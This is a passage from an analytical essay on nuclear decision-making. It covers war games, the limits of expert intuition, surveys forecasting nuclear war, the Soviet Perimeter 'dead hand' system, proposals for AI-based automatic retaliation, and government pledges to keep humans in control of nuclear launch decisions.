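The social scientists' format spread to universities and to the US government. Davison took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield developed it further. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior officials, officers and strategists took part. Players used nuclear weapons in only two games, when American troops were facing serious defeat, and participants regretted the decision afterwards.

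Pauly also searched the records for the players' reasons. Fear of retaliation came up in twelve games, the view that nuclear weapons would not be militarily useful in nine, and concern for reputation in eight. Ethical arguments came up in three and the fear of setting a precedent in one. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, praised the use of these records but found about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. He also pointed out that many of the published scenario descriptions are only a few words long. One is just "Poland crisis", which isn't enough to tell whether the players were ever tempted to use nuclear weapons.

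Pauly's senior players were much more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Their caution might reflect expertise, since officials know more than students about how governments and alliances work. It might equally reflect habits formed in office, or the presence of colleagues who would remember a reckless move. Some evidence suggests that the games resembled real crises up to the point of nuclear use. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had taken part in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling, said during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that the crisis showed how realistic the games were.

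But in 24 of the 26 games the players stopped before anyone used a nuclear weapon, so they practised avoiding a nuclear war but not conducting or ending one. Emery notes that RAND's social scientists also left out accidents and launches caused by misperception. Their players therefore never rehearsed what a president would face with seven minutes to judge a warning.

In a more recent war game, described in the blog post *Nuclear War Games (2024)*, 3 of 15 runs ended in general nuclear war. That rate of 20 per cent, like the 8 per cent from Pauly's 2 games in 26, is not a reliable estimate of the real chance, because both depend on the scenarios the designers chose. A more desperate scenario would have raised them. *Nuclear War Games (2024)* concludes that actions on the battlefield cannot control nuclear escalation once it has started, but 15 runs are too few to support that conclusion, particularly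 when 12 of them stopped short of general nuclear war.

*The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* (Anderson, 2022) makes the more modest claim that senior leaders, especially civilians, should use such exercises to learn about crisis decisions, because discussions of deterrence focus on hardware and neglect psychology. Leaders can learn this from a game even if it has no predictive value.

### Where practice produces skill

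Psychologists have studied when practice produces skill and when it produces only confidence. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), approached the question from opposite experiences. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action, checked it mentally and got it right. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, even after the results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

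Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues, meaning signs that reliably indicate what will happen next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition.

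A situation can be regular and still uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because good moves raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it. This can hold for warfare only where people have fought often enough to learn which moves are good.

Their standard is broader than Wiener's definition of an expert as an experienced man, because it counts imagined practice. Fire commanders had learned partly from fires they had only discussed or pictured. A war game could therefore create expertise if its feedback were accurate. In the social scientists' game, the feedback came from referees, who decided how foreign governments and publics would react. The referees had some history to go on for the period before nuclear use, but a player who adjusted to their rulings on anything later was learning the referees' opinions.

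Applied to the parts of a nuclear conflict, the two conditions give very different results.

| Activity | Are there regular cues? | Is there practice with quick, clear feedback? | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what one weapon does | Yes, from physics | Yes, from past test explosions | Strong for blast and radiation, weaker for fires in cities |
| Operating warning radars | Yes, for recognising a launch | Yes, from missile tests and space launches, but none from an attack | Strong for detecting and tracking missiles, untested for recognising an attack |
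| Crisis diplomacy | Some | Little: few crises, with disputed lessons | Partial |
| Running a nuclear exchange | Unknown | None | None |

Radar operators regularly see rockets rise and soon find out what they were, so they learn what launches and faults look like. But they have never seen a nuclear attack on their country, so they cannot have learned from experience how to tell a real one from a convincing false alarm.

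Diplomats learn over a career how governments bargain, and much of this may carry over to a nuclear crisis. But the feedback from such crises can mislead, because a leader whose reckless threat happens to work sees the same result as one who judged the risk correctly. For a nuclear exchange there is no feedback at all, because there has never been one, and so nobody has seen which cues lead to which outcomes.

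Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise", meaning that people in a profession are skilled at some of its tasks and unskilled at others. They think it is normal, and a source of overconfidence, because people cannot tell where their skill ends. People tend to feel more confident when the available information is consistent, even if it is poor. The head of Strategic Command knows American forces and procedures very well, and may feel just as certain about how Moscow would react to a limited strike. A president listening to the one-minute briefing in Blair's timeline would have no way to tell which of the commander's judgements were based on skill.

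The same problem limits automation. Simple formulas often outperform professionals when the cues are weak, as in predicting which borrowers will default, because a formula applies the cues in the same way every time. But according to Kahneman and Klein, building a formula requires, among other things, a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome. Lenders have many thousands of past loans, whereas there are no cases of nuclear war for either a statistician or a general to learn from.

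### Forecasts of nuclear war

Somebody who could not run a nuclear war might still be good at judging how likely one is. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of such judgements, carried out for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. The researchers asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters" for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on the project's two surveys.

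The median estimate was 5 per cent among specialists and 1 per cent among superforecasters, while a sample of the American public gave 10 per cent. Specialists know far more about the weapons and the governments that have them. Superforecasters have had the long practice with quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, but on questions about more ordinary events. The survey cannot show which advantage matters more for this forecast.

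Reaching 2045 without a catastrophe would not settle it either, because both groups expect that outcome. The specialists' figure implies a 95 per cent chance of it, and the superforecasters' a 99 per cent chance. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two figures should end up about 51 per cent confident in the superforecasters', so twenty years of waiting would provide almost no feedback.

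Earlier surveys have the same weakness. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and their median estimate was 20 per cent. No attack came, but that does not show the estimate was too high, because an event with a 20 per cent chance does not happen four times out of five. In a 1997 survey, 11 nuclear experts gave a median chance of 29 per cent that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, and 23 people without specialist training gave a median of 30 per cent.

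Medians also don't show how far individuals disagree. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and forecasters attended workshops on imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance that it would escalate from each step to the next. The later steps were, in order, further deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, regional nuclear use by the adversary, American nuclear use and a nuclear attack on an American state.

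The last outcome lies five steps up, so modest disagreements about each step multiply. Someone who gives each step a 10 per cent chance puts the last outcome at 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent puts it at 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The actual answers differed even more, spanning twenty orders of magnitude for one crisis with China. If that crisis happened once a second, an all-out nuclear war would be expected after about eleven seconds by one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The Carnegie Endowment adds that differences among the very smallest figures probably mean little, since people who give them presumably consider the attack too unlikely to think about, but the disagreement remains enormous without them.

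A participant's field made no difference to the estimates. Participants said they were uncertain, but their estimates were confident. The average participant gave a probability of 70 to 75 per cent to just one of the sixteen routes from the initial crisis to an attack on an American state. Yet for every crisis, participants chose at least five different routes as the most likely. Most of them must have been overconfident, as Kahneman and Klein would expect of people who have never had feedback.

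Open Nuclear Network, which worked on the 2024 survey, now works with the Forecasting Research Institute and two other groups to forecast particular crises, according to its *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025). These forecasts could at least be checked against what happens, since crises are more frequent than nuclear wars.

### Objections to the experts, and the reply

Some critics think that the whole profession claims knowledge it does not have. In "No Apocalypse, Not Now" (1984), the French philosopher Jacques Derrida argued that nuclear war had never taken place, because the bombs of 1945 ended a conventional war. He said it existed only in speech and writing, such as doctrines, scenarios and threats. He therefore thought that nobody had exclusive expertise in it and that scholars of texts had as much right to discuss it as strategists. Like Wiener, he questioned confident accounts of how a nuclear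 war would go. He did not deny that the weapons were real, and his argument does not cast doubt on physicists' knowledge of them.

Carol Cohn, who spent time among American defence intellectuals in the 1980s, described how such confidence arises. As Emery reports, she found that they spoke an abstract technical language in which talk of human suffering sounded inexpert. A "limited nuclear war" made sense in this language because its speakers assumed that leaders would be calm and would know exactly which weapons had hit them. Fluency in the language could be mistaken for knowledge of nuclear war.

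In *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons* (2013), Ward Wilson challenges the evidence by arguing that the Soviet Union's entry into the war, rather than the atomic bombs, led Japan to surrender. Historians dispute this, but the dispute supports his broader complaint about the evidence, since strategists built much of their thinking about nuclear threats on that one case. The Carnegie Endowment also doubts the case's relevance, because Japan did not know that the bomb existed and so could not have surrendered beforehand out of fear of an atomic attack.

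The strategists' best reply is that governments have to decide anyway. In autumn 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence put the chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. Nobody could check that number, but the administration still had to decide how to warn Moscow and which weapons to send to Ukraine. Officials who refuse to estimate a risk still act on some assumption about it, and their colleagues cannot examine that assumption unless it is stated.

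Vague words can be worse than doubtful numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30 per cent but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

The reply works only if analysis does not make people overconfident. A bad theory of limited nuclear war might remove a leader's fear of starting one, and in that case imperfect analysis would be worse than none. Analysis is safest when its conclusion does not depend on numbers nobody knows. The Carnegie Endowment's participants disagreed wildly about the chance of nuclear war, but their estimates drew attention to the danger of early nuclear alerts, which policymakers had largely neglected. The estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 per cent chance it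 would do so before the crisis had killed another hundred people. A government can try to prevent early alerts without knowing whether the risk of all-out war is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 billion.

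## The case for automatic retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate that a government may be unable to carry out. An attack could kill the only people who can order retaliation, or land before they have decided. Supporters of automatic retaliation therefore want a system that would order a nuclear counter-attack once preset conditions were met, with little or no further human decision. The government would decide its response in peacetime, when it has years to think, and an enemy would gain nothing by killing or rushing the country's leaders.

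This idea avoids part of Wiener's objection. He doubted that anyone could program a machine to fight a nuclear war well, but a retaliation machine only has to recognise an attack and strike back. Its designers hope that the threat alone will deter an attack.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard said on American radio that a set of hydrogen bombs could cover the world in radioactive dust and kill everyone. The *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) follows the writer P. D. Smith in treating this as the first mention of a doomsday machine.

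Herman Kahn turned the idea into a thought experiment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He supposed that a device able to destroy all human life could be built for about $10 billion and buried out of reach of any attack. A computer linked to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

Kahn thought that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He wrote that the doomsday machine might well beat any real force on the first five counts, but he rejected it because it was not controllable. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene once the bombs had gone off. He did not think that giving a person the final decision would make it acceptable. Kahn was attacking the belief that a more terrible and certain punishment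 always makes a better deterrent, and he insisted that a weapon also be judged by what happens when deterrence fails.

### When a threat of retaliation works

The reasoning behind deterrence fits into a short formula. Let *G* be what an attacker expects to gain, *L* what retaliation would cost the attacker, and *p* the probability that retaliation follows. The attacker refrains when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

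Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker gains 50 from an attack and loses 1,000 if the victim retaliates. The attacker refrains if the probability of retaliation is above 5 per cent. If the victim's leaders survive, that probability might be 90 per cent, for an expected loss of 900. If killing the leaders first cuts it to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 20, which is less than the gain, so the attacker is no longer deterred. An automatic system that restores the probability to 80 per cent would deter the attacker again.

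In the same example, raising the probability from 90 to 99 per cent would make no difference, because 90 per cent is already enough to deter. Automation adds to deterrence only where an attacker believes that a first strike could prevent retaliation. The attacker might expect the leaders to be dead or still deliberating, or expect the survivors to see no point in killing millions of people after deterrence has failed. An attacker who knows that retaliation is automatic cannot count on any of these.

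The formula leaves out attackers who do not weigh gains against losses. The gain from attacking can also rise sharply in a crisis. A government that expects to be hit within the hour may see an enormous gain in destroying the other side's missiles, and may then attack even if retaliation is nearly certain.

### How Perimeter worked

The nearest real counterpart to Kahn's machine is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or informally the Dead Hand. Nikita Khrushchev had said in 1959 that Soviet rockets would fire automatically, but Perimeter grew out of fears of the late 1970s. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history called *The Dead Hand*, explained in an interview with Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders were afraid of a strike that would kill them before they could respond. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that made them a target, and Pentagon officials leaked that part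 so that Moscow would know. NATO was also preparing to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that virtually all the officials had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike.

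American leaders faced the same danger and relied more on people. Presidents authorised some generals and admirals in advance to order a nuclear response under certain conditions. From 1961 to 1990 the United States also kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, whose crew could order a launch if ground command centres were destroyed. Blair (2014) wrote that such delegation was anathema to the centralised Soviet political system, and that the Soviet Union instead built an apparatus to automate retaliation.

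Pieced together from Blair, Hoffman and Thompson, Perimeter would work as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. The General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which enables the station to issue a launch order without further word from above.
2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil by measuring ground tremors, radiation and air pressure.
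3. If they register an explosion, the equipment checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If the links work and no further sign of attack appears for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, since somebody is still alive to give the order.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow.
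5. On a launch order, command rockets take off from protected silos or mobile launchers. During a flight of about 30 minutes they pass over the missile fields and transmit the order to the nuclear missiles, which fire without any action by their own crews.

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) described a full test of Perimeter on 13 November 1984. The General Staff activated the radio station from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and the station launched a command rocket from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the test but took it for an ordinary one. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to an essay in West Hawaii Today (2012) on Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist who helped to perfect the system.

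### How much the officers decide

Everyone who has described Perimeter in detail says that people staff the bunker, but they disagree about what those people do. Yarynich told Thompson that the officers "can" launch, stressing the word. He also said that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985. Hoffman likewise says that Soviet leaders drew up plans for a system without the officers and dropped them as too risky. Blair, who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, described a smaller human role, in which a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is "totally automated".

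Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, disputes that version in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). He calls Perimeter a communication system that uses rockets in case other lines fail, and says it has no automatic response. He published a 1985 Communist Party document in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the party's military-industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. This is better evidence than anyone's memory, because Belyakov would hardly have asked for such a system if the one then entering service had already been fully automatic.

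It is unclear from the document how freely the officers could refuse. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the command system never operated in a fully automatic mode and that somebody would still have to assess the situation, but he says it is unknown how much autonomy the reserve post's operators would have. There is a human in the loop whether an officer weighs the evidence or works through a checklist. Thompson asked Yarynich whether a soldier alone underground, with every sign that his country had just been destroyed, wouldn't simply follow the checklist. Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

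Less is known about Perimeter today. Podvig expects that the basic procedures have stayed the same because the Soviet reasons for them still apply, but he acknowledges that some details may have changed and that Russia's doctrine now mentions launch on warning. His February 2025 account is largely a reconstruction from memoirs, interviews and Soviet papers. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. This shows that Russian politicians still find the name useful as a threat, but it is not evidence about the equipment.

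### A secret system that buys time

The Soviet government never told the United States about Perimeter. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and neither had the Soviet Union's own chief arms negotiator of the time. In terms of the formula, an attacker is deterred by the probability of retaliation it believes in, and a secret system cannot change that belief. Belyakov saw this, and added in brackets that the fully automated system should come with "a notification to the adversary". Hoffman and Yarynich both consider the secrecy a dangerous mistake.

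Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders, a purpose it could serve even in secret. Without it, a leader who receives a doubtful warning must either launch at once, perhaps because of a faulty radar or a flock of geese, or wait and risk being killed before he can retaliate. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait. If the warning is false, no explosions follow and nothing is launched. If it is real, the officers in the bunker can retaliate after his death. An explosion on one's own territory is also much easier to confirm than a distant launch.

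Podvig's account of the launch procedure supports this explanation, which came from two insiders more than twenty years later, one of them proud of a system he had helped to build. The first step in a suspected attack was a "preliminary command", which enabled the communication channels to carry a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The leadership could issue it on fairly weak evidence and then wait for explosions. Even then, they could choose not to respond, for example if a single detonation looked accidental. Podvig does not attribute this ability to wait to Perimeter alone. Soviet planners needed only a small part of their force to survive. Under the assumptions in one document, about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would be left, and these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who expects that has less reason to hurry, whatever happens to the command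 posts.

The argument also depends on the leader's trust in the system. If he doubts that the sensors, officers and rockets will work after an attack, he still has a reason to launch early. He would also switch the system on during a crisis, when frightened crews are on alert and false signals are most likely to look convincing. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know, but clearly higher at such times.

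Yarynich said in praise of the system, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military." Wiener had suspected that people would want such machines for this reason. The relief from responsibility may do some good here if it lets a frightened leader wait, but it passes the decision to a junior officer who knows less about what has happened.

### A proposal for an American system

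In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States consider a system of its own, based on artificial intelligence. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave the president too little time. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch, before the president's briefing begins in Blair's timeline. Stealthy cruise missiles can take routes that radars have trouble following.

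They considered three alternatives to automatic retaliation. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, but this would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. It could strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, but they called this antithetical to American values. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries to put them under the same pressure, in the hope that they would agree to arms control. Under automatic retaliation, the president would approve responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the launch.

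Lowther and McGiffin hedged the idea heavily. They wrote that the failures of artificial intelligence are numerous and that their main concern was the shrinking decision time, whichever remedy the country chose. Their remark that nuclear conflict, unlike the game of Go, allows "no iterative learning process" came close to Wiener's argument. They thought a narrow system that applies its programmers' criteria would therefore be easier to design than one that learns. Such a system would not need to learn from experience of nuclear war, but its programmers would still have to decide in advance what counts as an attack and how large a reply it deserves.

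The system Lowther and McGiffin describe would go well beyond Perimeter because it would choose the response itself and act much earlier. Perimeter waits for explosions and for silence from the leadership, whereas the American system would respond to its own assessment of incoming weapons, possibly while the president was alive and before anything had exploded. A false warning could lead straight to a launch. The best argument for Perimeter, that it lets leaders wait for proof, counts against the American proposal.

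Automation also would not save the Americans whose deaths Lowther and McGiffin cite as an objection to the first option, unless the threat of retaliation prevented the attack. Retaliation cannot stop warheads already in flight. The submarines at sea should survive a first strike, but the authority to use them may be lost. A government can preserve that authority with reserve commanders or a system that activates only after detecting nuclear explosions.

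The proposal drew criticism within weeks. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a news article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summed it up as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button, which describes the fourth option but omits the hedging around it. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Lowther and McGiffin held to their position, and in March 2024 they published *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks, the online defence journal that had carried both their first article and O'Brien's reply. The United States has instead committed to keeping a human in the loop.

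### Weighing deterrence against false launches

A retaliation system can also launch when nobody has attacked. Automation therefore lowers the yearly risk of catastrophe only if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than the chance of a false launch that it adds. If *A* is the yearly chance of an attack without automation, *B* the chance with it, and *F* the added chance of a false launch, the condition is

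*A* − *B* > *F*.

Suppose that automation adds a false-launch risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. This risk accumulates because a system stays in service for decades. The chance of a year without a false launch is 0.999, so the chance of thirty such years is 0.999³⁰, or about 0.97. The risk over thirty years is therefore about 3 per cent. The table combines this figure with three invented levels of attack risk.

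| Yearly chance of attack without automation | Yearly chance of attack with automation | Total yearly risk with automation | Risk over 30 years without automation | Risk over 30 years with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 2.5 in 1,000 | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 in 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Automation halves the chance of attack in the first two rows, but reduces the total risk only in the first, where an attack was fairly likely to begin with. In the last row, it prevents every attack but still doubles the total risk. Deterrence can only remove the risk of attack that already exists, so the safer a country is without automation, the more reliable an automatic system has to be to reduce the total risk.

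Yarynich's argument counts in favour of automation, because a system that lets leaders wait may prevent launches they would otherwise order by mistake. In the middle row, if the annual chance that leaders would launch on a false warning is 0.8 in 1,000 without automation and 0.2 in 1,000 with it, the totals are 1.8 and 1.7 in 1,000 respectively. Automation is then slightly safer. A system that launches on warning, like the one Lowther and McGiffin describe, would not have this benefit because it would not let leaders wait.

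Engineers might try to calculate the risk of a false launch from the chance that each part of the system fails. RAND has used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main pathways to an inadvertent nuclear war. For Perimeter to launch by mistake, somebody must have switched it on, the sensors must wrongly register explosions, the links to the leadership must fail, and the officers must go ahead. With invented chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, the overall risk is 1 in 2 million. But multiplying the chances is correct only if the failures are independent, and an earthquake could shake the sensors and cut the cables at the same time. If every event that causes a false sensor reading also breaks the links, the risk is 1 in 20,000, a hundred times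 higher. According to Podvig, Soviet designers required that an unauthorised launch be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could confirm a figure that low, so it rests on the designers' assumptions about which failures can happen together.

Perimeter's record is too short to establish the risk of a false launch either. The system has been in service for about forty years without one. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of no false launches in that time would be 96 per cent, and at 1 in 100 a year it would still be 67 per cent. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 years without a false launch. It would take even longer for Perimeter, because this calculation assumes that the system is always switched on, and Perimeter is mostly dormant until a crisis.

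The effect on attacks is harder still to measure. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union before Perimeter was introduced in 1985, or afterwards, when American leaders did not know about it. Lowther and McGiffin write that once Washington learned of the system, it signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. This would be evidence that automatic retaliation can change an adversary's plans, but Hoffman's account makes that claim doubtful. He says that the Americans learned of Perimeter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when there was no longer a Soviet leadership to target.

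## The case for machine advice and a human decision

Many people who reject automatic retaliation still want software to interpret sensor data, look for faults and prepare options, while a person decides whether to launch and answers for the decision. Wiener similarly asked for systems that show what would happen if somebody pushed the button. Most nuclear-armed governments have promised to leave the decision to a person, but they have said much less about how machines may help that person.

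### What machines could add

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI could strengthen nuclear stability. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and by making it more certain that a country could retaliate after an attack. They also warned that careless use could end the world, so the benefits depend on designs that allow for the weaknesses of both people and machines. General Cotton took the same side in 2025, when he told Congress that Strategic Command would use AI to speed up human decisions.

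Such optimism may be unusual. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes using the chatbot Perplexity to search for writing on the subject since 2022. Apart from work on arms control and anything that came from the US military or described its views, most of the several hundred results were negative. A chatbot's search is a rough measure of opinion, and this one left out the US military, which has good reasons to look for benefits.

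The American command system probably takes in more data than any group of officers can follow. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 of its component systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, and many ordinary military sensors and networks also feed into it. Software could compare a satellite's reading with the weather, the angle of the sun and the sensor's recent behaviour before an officer finished reading the first message. It might detect that a sensor now reporting missiles has been drifting for an hour.

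Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors produce 1,000 puzzling signals a year and that software correctly explains 990 of them. Officers could then spend a hundred times as long on each of the remaining ten. Engineers could check many of the 990 explanations, because test launches become known and faults turn up in maintenance. But they have never had a real attack to test the software on, so they could not check whether it would mistake one for something harmless. The Singapore research school RSIS, in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), warns that training data are scarce in this field and that a system may do well in simulations but poorly in real operations.

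A cautious designer could let the software flag a warning as doubtful but never issue one by itself. Its mistakes would then lead people to wait during a real attack. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike could still retaliate after waiting, but one that depends on missiles in silos might lose most of them.

Machines could also help people think of more possibilities. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon should use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. He opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions, because he thinks the danger would probably outweigh the benefit. His proposal makes most sense in peacetime. Planners then have months to question a machine's suggestions and discard the bad ones, whereas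 a president with seven minutes to decide would have to trust most of them.

### How many minutes a machine could return

Supporters also hope that faster analysis would give the president longer to think. Blair's timeline for a land-based attack allows a rough estimate. If software cut the first assessment from four minutes to two, and the notification and conference call from five to three, the president would start deliberating at minute 6 instead of minute 10. If it also cut the time for giving, encoding and transmitting the order from three minutes to one, the deadline for the decision would move from minute 17 to minute 19.

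| | Blair's timeline | Faster assessment and notification | Faster transmission as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation starts | Minute 10 | Minute 6 | Minute 6 |
| Deadline for the decision | Minute 17 | Minute 17 | Minute 19 |
| Total time to deliberate | 7 minutes | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Time left after ground radars detect the missiles | 2–7 minutes | 2–7 minutes | 4–9 minutes |

The savings are invented, but the pattern in the last row would hold for other figures. Software cannot make the radars detect the missiles sooner, because the missiles first have to come within range, so minutes saved before the briefing give the president more time with satellite data alone. That time is still of some use, since advisers could join the call or somebody could telephone Moscow. Only minutes saved after the decision give the president longer with both satellite and radar data, and those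 minutes come from the steps in which people verify and pass on the order. A government that wants people to keep control of these steps has less room to speed them up.

The president also benefits only if the procedure gives him the minutes that the software saves. RSIS fears that rapid machine output will instead shorten the time for deliberation and diplomacy. Commanders who receive an assessment sooner may expect an answer sooner.

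### What governments have promised

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a guide last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements that governments have made since. It covers seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, omitting Israel and North Korea. The table gives the main statements.

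| Date | Government | Wording | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Joint working paper for a treaty conference |
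| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review |
| November 2024 | United States, China | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Affirmation by Presidents Biden and Xi |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not weaken the rule that there must be "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Statement of policy in a statute |
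| November 2025 | China | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility", with relevant weapons "under human control" | White paper |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | National report to a treaty conference |
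| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | National report to the same conference |

None of these texts is a treaty. A posture review sets out one administration's policy, and the next president can abandon it. Only the text from Congress is law. It is section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual defence policy statute, and it also protects the validation of messages from commanders. But Congress labelled the section a "sense of Congress", as AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* records, and wrote that AI "should not" compromise these safeguards. The section sets a policy but doesn't ban any particular system. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in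 early warning and strategic communications.

Congress has since legislated on military AI more broadly. According to the research group LawAI, the act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. One creates a Pentagon committee to set policy on the most advanced systems, and another requires a standard way to assess the models the department uses. It is unclear how either will apply to nuclear command. Drafts of the 2027 act cover autonomous weapons and AI purchases.

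China's position changed within a few months. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western commitment, as TechSpot reported in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. In November Xi joined Biden in affirming human control. Christopher Ford, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), says the two presidents addressed the "killer robots" question of whether leaders might let a machine start a nuclear war. Most people think of that question first, and the two governments could agree on it without discussing their warning systems.

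Russia prefers to make its own statements. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI, and that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Pakistan supports using that phrase for decisions on nuclear use. Russia is right that the phrase is vague, but the term "decisive role" in its own report is just as vague.

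### The United Nations vote

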